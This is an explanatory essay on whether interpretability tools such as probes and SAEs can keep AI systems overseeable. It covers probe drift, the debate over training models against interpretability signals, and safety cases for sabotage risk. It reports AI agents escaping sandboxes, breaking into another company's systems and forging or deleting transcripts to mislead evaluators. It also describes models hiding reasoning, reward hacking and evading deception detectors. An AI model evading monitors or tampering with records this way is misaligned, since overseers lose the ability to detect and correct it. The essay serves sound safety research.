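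The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how much models can do without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their reasoning whatever the researchers told them to omit, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

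A model's written reasoning can become less informative even if developers don't penalise it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. If more of a model's thinking happens only in its activations, tools that read activations become more important, and there is less text to check their results against.

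Some evidence suggests that internal signs of a behaviour last longer than outward ones. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in the underlying representations, in models fine-tuned on an artificial grammar with some of its rules deleted. A penalty on behaviour might therefore change a model's output long before it changes what a probe can detect.

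Activations are also more vulnerable than text because people can see only what a tool extracts from them. A harmless-looking change in encoding can defeat the tool completely, whereas people read text directly and can often still understand it when a model rewords it. The Google episode is good evidence that pressure can stop a readable channel from revealing behaviour it used to reveal, but it doesn't show how much pressure activations would withstand.

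### Tools that go stale

Activation probes can fail even when the model is under no pressure to produce a clean reading. Developers often train a probe once and keep using it while they update the model, but the updates move the information that the probe reads. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. Correcting for rotation alone made up for about half of the drift.

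Even a small update to a model can make probes perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on 256 examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. Quantisation alone, which stores the weights at lower precision, did not cause a comparable drop.

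*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that how much an update damages a monitor depends on what the update teaches. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information. Such a probe is therefore least reliable when a developer uses it to check whether privacy training worked. Retraining the probes on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance.

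Retraining the probe doesn't always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score for probes retrained at each stage fell to 0.792. Retraining recovered only about half of the loss. The remaining drop could mean that the model had lost some of the information or now encoded it in a form the probe couldn't read.

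*The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) discusses a larger failure in an experiment by the research group FAR.AI. After ordinary training on a coding task, with no penalty from any detector, the AUC of deception probes outside the training domain fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

Drift affects some parts of a model more than others. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with versions trained further to be useful assistants. Probes trained on the base model still worked at the positions where the model was reading a text, but less well at the position where it formed its answer. A probe placed where the model is reading may therefore keep working longer, but it would reveal less about what the model decided to do.

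A developer can detect drift by testing the old probe on new activations from labelled examples. This is easy when the probe looks for private information, because anyone can write a sentence containing a telephone number. It is much harder when the probe looks for a capable model's hidden aims, because the developer may have only staged examples of deception, and a probe that works on those could still miss real deception.

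### A model that knows about the tools

The last route requires the most of the model. It would need to have rough information about what a tool detects, a reason to avoid detection, and a way to avoid it. Published research could supply the information. The way to avoid detection is less obvious, because a model that can discuss probes can't necessarily control its own activations. It might influence them indirectly, by behaving in training in ways that prevent certain changes. A model working as an agent inside the developer's systems could also tamper with the tool's code or records without controlling its activations.

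Agents have already tampered with written records. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found successful small-scale forgery in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts.

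The agents tampered with the explanation pipeline, not the computation, by changing what a reader would see. The incident shows that agents may try to mislead an evaluator they only expect to exist. It doesn't show whether they could have misled a tool that read their activations, because there is no sign that anyone used one. METR's 91-page report doesn't mention activations or interpretability, and the main model was no longer available for the investigators to query.

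Henry argues that a model can defeat behavioural testing by behaving differently when watched, but that this doesn't obviously defeat a tool that reads what the model is computing. Such a tool has an advantage if it can detect that the model has recognised the test. A tool that looks for misbehaviour may find nothing, because a model that behaves well during a test may not compute anything harmful then.

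### What AISI expects

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, examines what could make AI systems harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It draws on a literature review, original analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It concludes that oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers intervene, including text-based reasoning and internal representations that people can interpret.

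The report calls white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers are starting to use simple probes in some products. More advanced methods help with experimental audits but aren't ready for broad safety-critical use. This is an expert judgement about the coming years, before AI fully automates AI research, and not a measurement of how often the tools fail.

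Current tools have had some successes. Taylor, the lead author, personally thinks researchers can usually find a goal deliberately hidden in a model when the model is aware of it, for example with white-box methods. Isolated backdoors and other problems that the model can't report are usually much harder to find. These successes come from models that researchers built for testing, so they are little evidence of how well the same methods would work on a model that has been under pressure to defeat them.

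The experts disagreed about several matters. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four:

- whether models will come to reason mainly in internal states instead of text
- whether watching and restricting a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm
- whether staged opportunities to misbehave provide meaningful evidence about a model
- whether training a model to be honest or open about its reasoning will still work in real use

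Taylor mentions a further dispute, about how far models will develop concepts that humans don't have and how much this would matter.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their results mostly concern text and actions, but their mathematics tests bear on the dispute about internal reasoning because they show that a text-based model can already do a substantial amount of work without writing it down.

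UK AISI warns that labelling SAE features by the words that activate them may not work for a model that reasons without words. A feature could also correspond to a concept people have no name for, as might happen in a model that plays chess better than any human. The feature's label could then be misleading even without any pressure on the SAE.

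## Should developers train models on interpretability signals?

A developer with a probe that detects deception can keep it as a test for the finished model, or train the model until the probe stops flagging it. Many AI safety researchers think training on the probe is a serious mistake, because it puts optimisation pressure on the tool that would otherwise show whether the training had worked. In 2026 others replied that some versions may be safe and useful. Much of the disagreement is about facts nobody has measured yet, but some of it comes from treating very different procedures as one.

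### Four ways to use a reading in training

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, set out the main options in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026):

1. The developer adds the reading to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and computes gradients through the tool.
2. The developer uses the reading as a reward in reinforcement learning, without computing gradients through the tool.
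3. The developer edits the activations during training, for example by adding a fixed vector or removing the direction that represents an unwanted concept.
4. The developer does any of these while regularly retraining the tool on the changing model.

Suppose a probe computes its reading as a weighted sum of the activations, *r* = *w* · *h*, and flags high values. If the developer adds λ*r* to the loss, the gradient with respect to the activations includes λ*w*. Every training step then pushes the activations toward a lower reading, whatever the model is writing. Moving the information to a direction the probe doesn't measure may require a much smaller change to the model than removing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

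A reward carries less information about the probe. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the developer lowers the reward of any answer the probe flags. Training then makes flagged answers less likely and the others more likely. The calculation doesn't use the probe's weights, so it doesn't show how to change the activations behind a given answer to avoid a flag.

Developers can edit a model's activations directly during training, without using a penalty. If the activations are (3, 4) and the first number represents an unwanted concept, setting it to zero leaves (0, 4). While the edit is applied, using that number can't improve the model's performance, so training should favour another way of doing the task. The model may still learn to represent the concept somewhere else.

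Nanda worries most about regularly retraining the probe. If a developer trains a model against a frozen probe and the information moves, a new probe can probably find it afterwards. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, it follows the information each time it moves, so training pushes the model towards representing the information in a way that no such probe can read. One reader objected that if the information is still readable after moving once, it may keep moving in the same harmless way. Nanda replied that repeated rounds would eventually make probing impossible. Neither offered measurements, and Nanda also thinks that retraining the probe would make the method better at changing behaviour.

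### The case for keeping the tools out

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, gave the objection its popular name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output *X* by some method *M*, and people use a technique *T* to analyse *M*. Mowshowitz would let developers train on *X* but never on *M* or *T*, because *T* is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. He also quotes an earlier argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that penalising the unaligned thoughts a detector finds favours thoughts that are more aligned, but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

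In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen explains why activations might deserve more protection than outputs. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if that has become unreliable, can check the activations that produced it. But if the developer trains on the activations themselves and the interpretability tool then finds no problem, either the bad behaviour has gone or the tool no longer detects it, and the developer has no earlier stage to check to find out which.

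Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. Non-linear probes may keep working after linear ones fail, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for others intact. This is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but the case for training then depends on how much training against one tool also weakens the others, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

Schoen also worried that AI companies will tend to assume a method doesn't cause concealment, and use it if it helps, unless somebody has shown that it does. Nanda thought that outside researchers could easily run the necessary experiments, even if the company selling the method did not. Those experiments would settle whether concealment occurs in a test model, but not whether it has occurred in a company's private model.

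Developers could not follow a complete ban on optimisation pressure. Mowshowitz argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model applies some pressure, and quotes a passage in which OpenAI raises the same possibility. If developers fix only the faults in their training tasks that a monitor reveals, they may favour the faults it can't reveal. OpenAI had found no evidence of this effect. Developers could avoid all pressure only by never letting a test influence a decision, which would make the test useless. They therefore have to weigh how much pressure each use creates against what it achieves.

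### Discarding a flagged model or retraining it

Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 20 are deceptive. Its tool flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones, so it flags 18 deceptive models and 4 honest ones. If the company discards these 22, 2 of the remaining 78 models are deceptive (2.6%).

The company could instead train the flagged models until they pass. Suppose this makes half of the 18 deceptive ones honest, teaches the other half only to pass, and leaves the honest ones unharmed. All 100 models would then pass, but 11 would be deceptive: the 9 that learned only to pass and the 2 that the tool missed. That 11% is better than the 20% left by doing neither, but about four times the share left by discarding the flagged models. Training would match discarding only if it made about 97% of the flagged deceptive models honest.

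*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives a formula that explains the difference:

odds of honesty after passing = odds before the test × (honest models' chance of passing ÷ deceptive models' chance of passing).

When the company discards flagged models, the odds start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Passing the test multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, which gives 38 to 1. Training raises the starting odds to 89 to 11, or about 8 to 1. But every model now passes, so passing doesn't change the odds, and they stay at about 8 to 1.

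The example builds on an argument by Matt MacDermott in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). His analogy is trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence is a good way to find such a person, but if a poster announces both the sentence and the prize, people who speak no French will look up the translation. MacDermott assumed that training would disguise the failing models without fixing any of them. The 50% in the example is more optimistic, but nobody knows the true figure for a capable model.

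The result also depends on how many candidates are deceptive:

| Deceptive models among 100 candidates | Deceptive share after discarding flagged models | Deceptive share after training them, if half are truly fixed | Share that training must fix to match discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6% | 11% | 97% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 27.5% | 90% |
| 95 | 67% | 52% | 33% |

When almost every candidate is deceptive, most models that pass are deceptive ones the tool missed, so even mediocre training does better than discarding those that fail. But neither result in the last row would justify using the model. The table's figures also depend on the tool's assumed error rates, and a probe tested only on staged deception may miss a much larger share of real deception.

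A developer who discards a model also needs a replacement. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* considers training runs that cost $10 billion each, where a company might accept only a few failures before abandoning the approach. A developer who can afford only one run and will release the model whatever the test shows gains nothing from testing it.

The candidates may not be independent either, since one company's models usually share data, methods and staff. In an extreme case, a training recipe might have a 20% chance of always producing deceptive models and an 80% chance of always producing honest ones. A company that kept retraining until a model passed would eventually get one with either kind of recipe, so the released model would still have a 20% chance of being deceptive. But a single flag would raise the probability that the recipe produces deceptive models from 20%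 to 82%. The company should therefore change the recipe after a flag rather than just retrain with the same one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* likewise concludes that the best use of a good test is to learn which training ideas to abandon.

### The case for training on internals

Nanda points out that all training rewards some measurable stand-in for what developers want, and that judging only outputs can miss a model that behaves well because it detects that it is in training. The model's activations might reveal this even when its answer doesn't. If developers could reward a model for acting well for the right reasons, they could correct faults that don't show in its outputs.

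Nanda's main technical argument is that training tends to produce whatever behaviour is easiest to learn. A tool that can be fooled can therefore still work, as long as learning a shortcut and hiding it from the tool is harder than learning the desired behaviour. Suppose a model would learn the shortcut after 100 training steps and the desired behaviour after 130. If fooling the tool takes another 50 steps, the hidden shortcut takes 150, and the model learns the desired behaviour first. If the desired behaviour took 1,000 steps, fooling the tool would have to take more than 900. A tool that is strong enough for one task could therefore be far too weak for another.

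This argument is about what a model learns first. If a disguised shortcut still gets more reward than honest work, the model may eventually learn it with longer training. The argument is more convincing when honest behaviour gets as much reward as the shortcut, because the model then has little to gain by fooling the tool. In experiments, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) found that training against deception detectors can make a model either honest or better at concealment.

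Nanda also questions how much developers would lose if training damaged their tools. In February 2026, Nanda trusted no existing lie detector and considered the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's published model reports experimental. Keeping a tool out of training protects less if the tool isn't yet reliable enough to use as a test. But such a tool is also poorly suited to training, because it misses more of the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. Training on it could also make the model harder to interpret with its successors, which developers may want to use as tests.

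### Goodfire and "intentional design"

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to make these methods part of ordinary model training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), its co-founder Thomas McGrath proposes inspecting what a model would learn from each example and choosing which parts to keep. In his illustration, the training data is a set of mathematics problems answered in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would improve the model's mathematics but also make it talk like a pirate. An SAE can break the proposed update into labelled features, so a developer could keep the improvement in mathematics without the pirate talk.

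Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model learns it another way. McGrath calls this "fighting" the training process and reports that other algorithms avoid the problem. But a reply in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing between parts of an update is safe only if people can identify and correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. SAE labels are often incomplete or wrong, so this is a serious objection to using them as the only safeguard.

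The company's main published demonstration is about hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire used probes to find suspect claims and prompt the model to retract or correct them. Other probes graded the corrections, and the grades served as rewards. When run alongside the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The probes still detected hallucinations after training.

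To protect the reward from changes in the model's activations, Goodfire ran the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text that the model in training wrote. The frozen copy's activations for a given text stay the same even if the trained model comes to represent falsehoods differently. But the reward then depends only on the text, so the probes can't detect a reason or plan that exists only in the trained model's activations.

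Hallucinations are a favourable test case because a model can usually avoid them by stating what it knows and admitting what it doesn't, and because people can check many factual claims independently. Neither advantage applies to hidden aims. The experiment shows that training on internal readings can work without ruining the probe, but it provides little evidence about deception by a model that could gain from staying undetected.

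### An exception based on the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, defended a narrower idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026). He agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he notes that people can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering. He takes this as evidence that the brain's reward system can respond to the contents of a belief, much as a developer might reward a model according to its activations.

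In Byrnes's account, this doesn't immediately corrupt a person's beliefs, because the brain updates beliefs to predict the world better and separately uses rewards to update desires. A language model has no such division, so a penalty can alter the same weights that produce the activations the tool reads.

Within days, Byrnes added a correction. A system might already be able to imagine two deceptive plans, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. With the separation, the reward wouldn't directly create the undetected plan, but it would make that plan more common if the system ever tried it. Byrnes presents the separation as a research direction that may not work, and developers couldn't apply it to current language models without first finding or creating a similar division inside them.

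### Does it help to keep gradients out of the tool?

The debate resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training models, and showed it reproducing the hallucination method. Critics on social media accused the company of building the forbidden technique. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) replied that the label should not apply to every use of a model's internals. It relies partly on a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard reinforcement learning with a probe as the reward puts pressure on which text the model produces, but creates no direct pressure to produce the same text with different activations.

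*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) argues that training still puts pressure on the model to evade the probe. Even if only 1 in 10,000 sampled answers were a lie that the probe missed, reinforcement learning could find and reinforce it. At that rate, a run with 10 million answers would contain 1,000 such lies. The post also argues that the published experiments are too short to show what happens in a long training run.

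A commenter defended the distinction, replying that a gradient through the probe directly pushes training to rotate the activations while leaving the text unchanged, whereas a reward based on the probe does not. Keeping gradients out of the probe blocks the most direct way of breaking it, but doesn't guarantee that the model becomes honest. Nanda adds that the reward models long used to train language models also score text by applying a simple formula to activations, apparently without ruining interpretability. However, those formulas measure the quality of answers rather than detect something the model might gain by hiding.

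### What a compromise would need

Several people in the dispute would accept some training on a model's internals if developers kept other tools out of training. Goodfire suggests using fast tools such as SAEs during training and saving slower, more thorough ones for the final test. A company has to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use methods that would be far too slow to run at every training step.

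The two sets of tools must fail in different ways. In the 100-model example, training left 11 deceptive models and 89 honest ones, all of which passed the original tool. If the company then applies a held-out tool that flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones, and discards every model it flags, about 1.3% of the models it keeps will be deceptive. But if the held-out tool misses every deceptive model that the original tool missed, all 11 get through, and the figure is 11.5%. If the company instead used both tools only to discard models, and their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.3%, but the company would discard 28 models rather than 14.

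McGrath notes that the most successful interpretability tools so far share assumptions about how models represent information, so training that breaks one may break others. Goodfire is more hopeful about flexible tools, such as language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers could test for shared weaknesses by training a model against one tool and then measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the behaviour that remains. Without such a test, holding a tool out of training doesn't establish that its readings are independent evidence.

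The developer would also have to keep some tools out of model selection and day-to-day adjustments, as well as the loss and the reward, because retrying until a tool gives a clean reading also optimizes the model against that tool. It would therefore need more than one tool in reserve, or have to limit how often it used the best one.

Finally, the developer should train a fresh probe on the finished model and compare it with the old one. If the fresh probe detects the behaviour and the old one doesn't, training has moved the information instead of removing it. If neither detects anything, the model may be honest, or the information may have become unreadable to both. The check needs labelled examples of misbehaviour, which may be harder to obtain after training has made the obvious cases rare.

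A developer can also respond to a reading without penalising it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) favours training on some signals, but lists gentler responses to detected misbehaviour, such as fixing the task that made a shortcut possible or leaving the flagged answers out of the training data. A developer could also identify the general principle the model broke and teach that. These responses still exert some pressure, but they may do more than a penalty to change the behaviour and less to hide it.

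### What developers say they do

Public commitments mostly concern written reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning of frontier models, and Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who reported that Anthropic had stated the same policy. Google says it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a milder norm. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* advises developers, all else being equal, to prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

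These policies leave room for interpretation. Schoen argues that OpenAI still optimises reasoning through deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that one stage of this method trains a model to imitate such reasoning. In the original version, the judge that later rewards the model sees only the model's answers. Teaching a model to think about the rules probably creates less pressure to hide bad intentions than penalising it for expressing them, but it still shapes the text that monitors read.

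Companies have also departed from their policies by accident, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such errors at Anthropic. OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading reasoning. According to Redwood Research's review of that report, OpenAI's measure of how well monitors could read the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Records showing that nobody trained on a tool's readings are therefore stronger evidence than a promise not to.

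None of these statements sets a rule for activations. In February 2026 Nanda said it would be very surprising if developers used internals to train frontier models in the near future, mainly because it would complicate delicate and expensive training systems. When a commenter suggested just using a probe's output as part of the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying" to build. Another commenter replied that it would take at most a few days.

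## What would a safety case based on interpretability have to show?

If records show that nobody trained a model on a probe's readings, those readings are more likely to be informative, but the records don't show that the model is safe. To show that, the developer also needs an argument from the readings to how the model will behave in use. A safety case sets out this argument so that other people can check each step.

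### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Engineers used safety cases long before AI. Under a British defence standard quoted by AISI, a safety case has to provide a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. In its version, the developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%.

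Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code for its own systems. It would build the case in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system and its setting, including the agent, the monitoring software and the staff who respond to alerts.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the agent copying its own weights to an outside server.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that no intruder can replace the agent's weights.
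4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue the same for the parts in combination, for example if the agent and an AI monitor worked together.

The developer then draws the argument as a flow chart. Each broad claim is supported by narrower ones, until every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Reviewers can give each claim a probability to see how quickly doubt adds up. If a conclusion needs six claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 74% chance that all six are true.

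Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Interpretability mainly supports the argument from trustworthiness. It might show that a model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or that it internally represents its actions as harmless. Clymer and colleagues thought both arguments would probably require fundamental research advances. They also recommend that reviewers consider a "risk case" arguing the opposite side alongside the safety case.

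### Anthropic's sketch

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published three hypothetical safety cases for models that might be capable of serious sabotage. The forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* explains the need for them. The simplest reason to think a model won't cause a catastrophe is that it can't, and developers lose this argument as models improve. ("ASL-4" was a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy at the time.) One of the sketches relies on interpretability and argues roughly as follows:

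1. The developer uses SAEs or similar tools to identify features of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. The model can't commit serious sabotage without activating these features, which would trigger a detailed review of the session.
3. The features almost never activate in real use. If they activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
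4. The method catches deliberately misaligned models, even when a separate team has built them to escape detection.
5. Nobody has trained the model against these measurements.
6. Without such training, the model couldn't work out how to alter its own activations to avoid detection.

Grosse said that none of the three sketches fully succeeded in addressing the risk of sabotage, and published them partly to invite criticism.

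### How do you find a feature that almost never activates?

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how a developer would identify the features of high concern. An SAE learns features from examples of the model's activations. If the model almost never intends to cause harm in ordinary use, an SAE trained on that use has almost no examples of the intent to learn from. Automatic labelling has the same problem because it relies on inputs that activate the feature.

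The examples therefore have to come from somewhere else. Goldowsky-Dill considered several sources:

- a version of the model from before its safety training
- transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model reads but didn't write
- the model itself, after the developer has told it to behave badly or altered its activations to make it do so

Instructions alone can't be enough, because a safe model should refuse to do something catastrophic even when told to. All these sources also depend on the feature working the same way when the model plans harm on its own initiative. The experiments on drift give some reason to doubt that it does, since probes trained on a base model worked less well at the position where its later version formed an answer.

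Features for less alarming behavior are easier to find. A deception feature learned from harmless lies, such as those a model tells while playing a dishonest car salesman, might also activate when the model hides a fault in code, but researchers would have to test whether it does. Anthropic's side replied that finding the features was an open problem. It suggested that combining features might work better, for example in an alarm that sounds when a feature for harmful intent is active but a feature for fictional characters isn't.

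A high AUC also doesn't establish that a feature can meet the limit of a handful of activations. Suppose a model handles a billion sessions, the developer accepts five false alarms, and the feature's activation in harmless sessions follows a bell curve, with harmful sessions following the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations. This feature separates the two kinds of session almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. But to get only five false alarms, the developer must set the alarm 5.7 standard deviations above the harmless average, and it then misses about 96% of harmful sessions. Real SAE features don't follow a bell curve, so the share they miss could be much lower or higher.

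### Would sabotage always activate the feature?

The sketch's most ambitious claim is that the model can't commit sabotage without activating a monitored feature. As a critic in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* points out, the evidence for this claim comes from ablation, which means switching a feature off to see what changes. If a deliberately misaligned model stops its sabotage when a feature is off, that model needed the feature, but another model might not need it.

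Suppose sabotage can happen through either feature *A* or feature *B*, and in every test model it happens through *A*. Switching off *A* prevents the sabotage in all of them, so *A* looks essential. If the deployed model uses *B* instead, a monitor that tracks *A* will miss the sabotage. The critic adds that the developer may have missed some features, or that sabotage may depend on a mechanism that features describe badly. More capable models would probably have more ways to commit sabotage.

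Another participant would be convinced if the same feature were necessary for misbehaviour in every one of a diverse and realistic set of test models, and if the developer found it with very little tuning on those examples. The participant would then be more than about 80% confident of catching any particular attempt, which would reduce the risk at least fivefold. But they doubted that developers would find such a feature, and worried that it might cause too many false alarms.

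The argument also depends on people doing two things that even a perfect interpretability tool couldn't guarantee. Reviewers would have to recognise sabotage when they examined a flagged session, and the developer would have to stop it before it did serious harm.

### What can tests on misaligned models establish?

The sketch relied on tests with three deliberately misaligned models. One critic guessed that after three successes, there might still be a one-in-three chance that the monitoring would fail completely in real use. Three successes are weak evidence, because a method that works on only half of all misaligned models would pass all three tests 12.5% of the time. A developer would need about 300 tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 1% of misaligned models.

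Even 300 tests would be enough only if the test models resembled those that might become misaligned by accident. Researchers at Anthropic studied probes on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. They built the probes from very general pairs of examples, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes worked across several base models, triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour.

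The researchers found that the sleeper agents' activations contained a prominent signal of whether a prompt would make them misbehave. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would contain a similar signal. The training that installed the trigger may have created the signal, in which case the probes' success would be little evidence that probes can detect accidental deception.

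Models built to escape detection provide a harder test, but the result depends on how hard their builders tried. Even if a few researchers fail to defeat a monitor in a month, thousands of training steps might still defeat it.

### Could a model change its own activations?

Even if nobody trains a model against an interpretability tool, the developer still has to show that the model couldn't learn to avoid the tool on its own. Grosse's sketch asserts that this would take abilities far beyond what Anthropic considered plausible. Grosse acknowledges in a note that a real safety case would have to justify this claim, and that Anthropic had no clear picture of what the justification would look like.

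A commenter on the forum post proposed measuring the ability. Researchers could ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as little as possible, and see whether larger models do better. They could also train models on this task and see how quickly they learn. Poor results would support the claim, but only for models that tried their best, and researchers would have to repeat the test for every new model. Controlling a feature for a bridge might also be easier or harder than controlling one for the model's own intentions.

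A developer that promises not to train against the measurements could still retry until a reading is clean, which can also select for models whose problems the tool misses. The case would have to cover how the developer trained and selected the model, and would be stronger if the developer had kept at least one tool out of both training and selection.

A model might also avoid detection by tampering with records, as the OpenAI agents did with their transcripts. A developer that relies on SAE readings therefore has to show that the model can't edit the software that produces them or the files that store them.

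### Which manipulation results threaten such a case?

An interpretability case like Anthropic's needs its tools to have four properties. The table shows which of the earlier results cast doubt on each.

| What the case needs | Results that cast doubt on it | Limits of those results |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the monitored features cover every way of committing sabotage | Networks trained to hide their use of one column may have switched to stand-ins | These were small networks that processed tables of data |
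| Faithfulness: each feature means what its label says | A feature for rifles had a visualisation of a penguin, and altering an SAE's decoder changed what its features did to a model | Someone had to alter the network or the SAE |
| Stability: a small change in wording doesn't silence a feature | Changing one token switched off about 90% of the SAE features that Li and colleagues targeted | They chose the token for that purpose |
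| Independence from training: the readings stay informative as the model changes | Some models trained against a fixed monitor still produced harmful outputs but no longer triggered it, and ordinary updates made other probes fail | Later probes could sometimes recover the information |

The last row is the most direct threat, because those experiments used language models and tools that read their activations.

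The stability results are less worrying for a monitor that tracks only a few chosen features. Swapping in a synonym never switched off the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked, so accidental rewording may do little harm. The monitor is less safe against a user who deliberately chooses words to keep it from raising an alarm.

Training can also make SAEs unstable. SAEs trained from different random starting points can differ, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures. A developer should check whether a second SAE, trained separately on the same model, also finds the features of high concern. If it doesn't, those features may reflect the first SAE more than the model.

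Most of the experiments on attribution maps don't apply to Anthropic's sketch. They exploit sharp turns in the gradient or the model's responses to unrealistic inputs, but the sketch's monitor doesn't use that gradient and reads activations produced by real inputs. The proof that almost any map is compatible with the same decisions therefore doesn't show that an SAE feature can stay inactive during sabotage. Tricks that exploit the artificial queries of LIME and SHAP don't apply to the sketch either.

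The one exception is when a developer uses gradients to work out which features contributed to a harmful output, and then monitors those features. The gradient calculation would produce an attribution map over features instead of pixels, and similar weaknesses could lead the developer to choose the wrong features. A reviewer therefore needs to know which tools the developer used at every stage, including when choosing what to monitor.

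Good news doesn't transfer automatically either. Evidence that smoothing makes saliency maps harder to manipulate is no reason to trust an SAE.

### What has Anthropic published since?

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of a safety case, focused on Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the model's actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection.

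An internal team and METR reviewed the report, with access to some passages that Anthropic removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). METR (2025) found the evidence generally clear and reasonably complete. Both teams accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

Anthropic had originally planned a simpler argument, which Bowman (2025) describes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. It had three separate pillars: the model isn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, it doesn't intend any, and the company would stop it if it tried. If the pillars were independent and each had a 10% chance of failing, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time.

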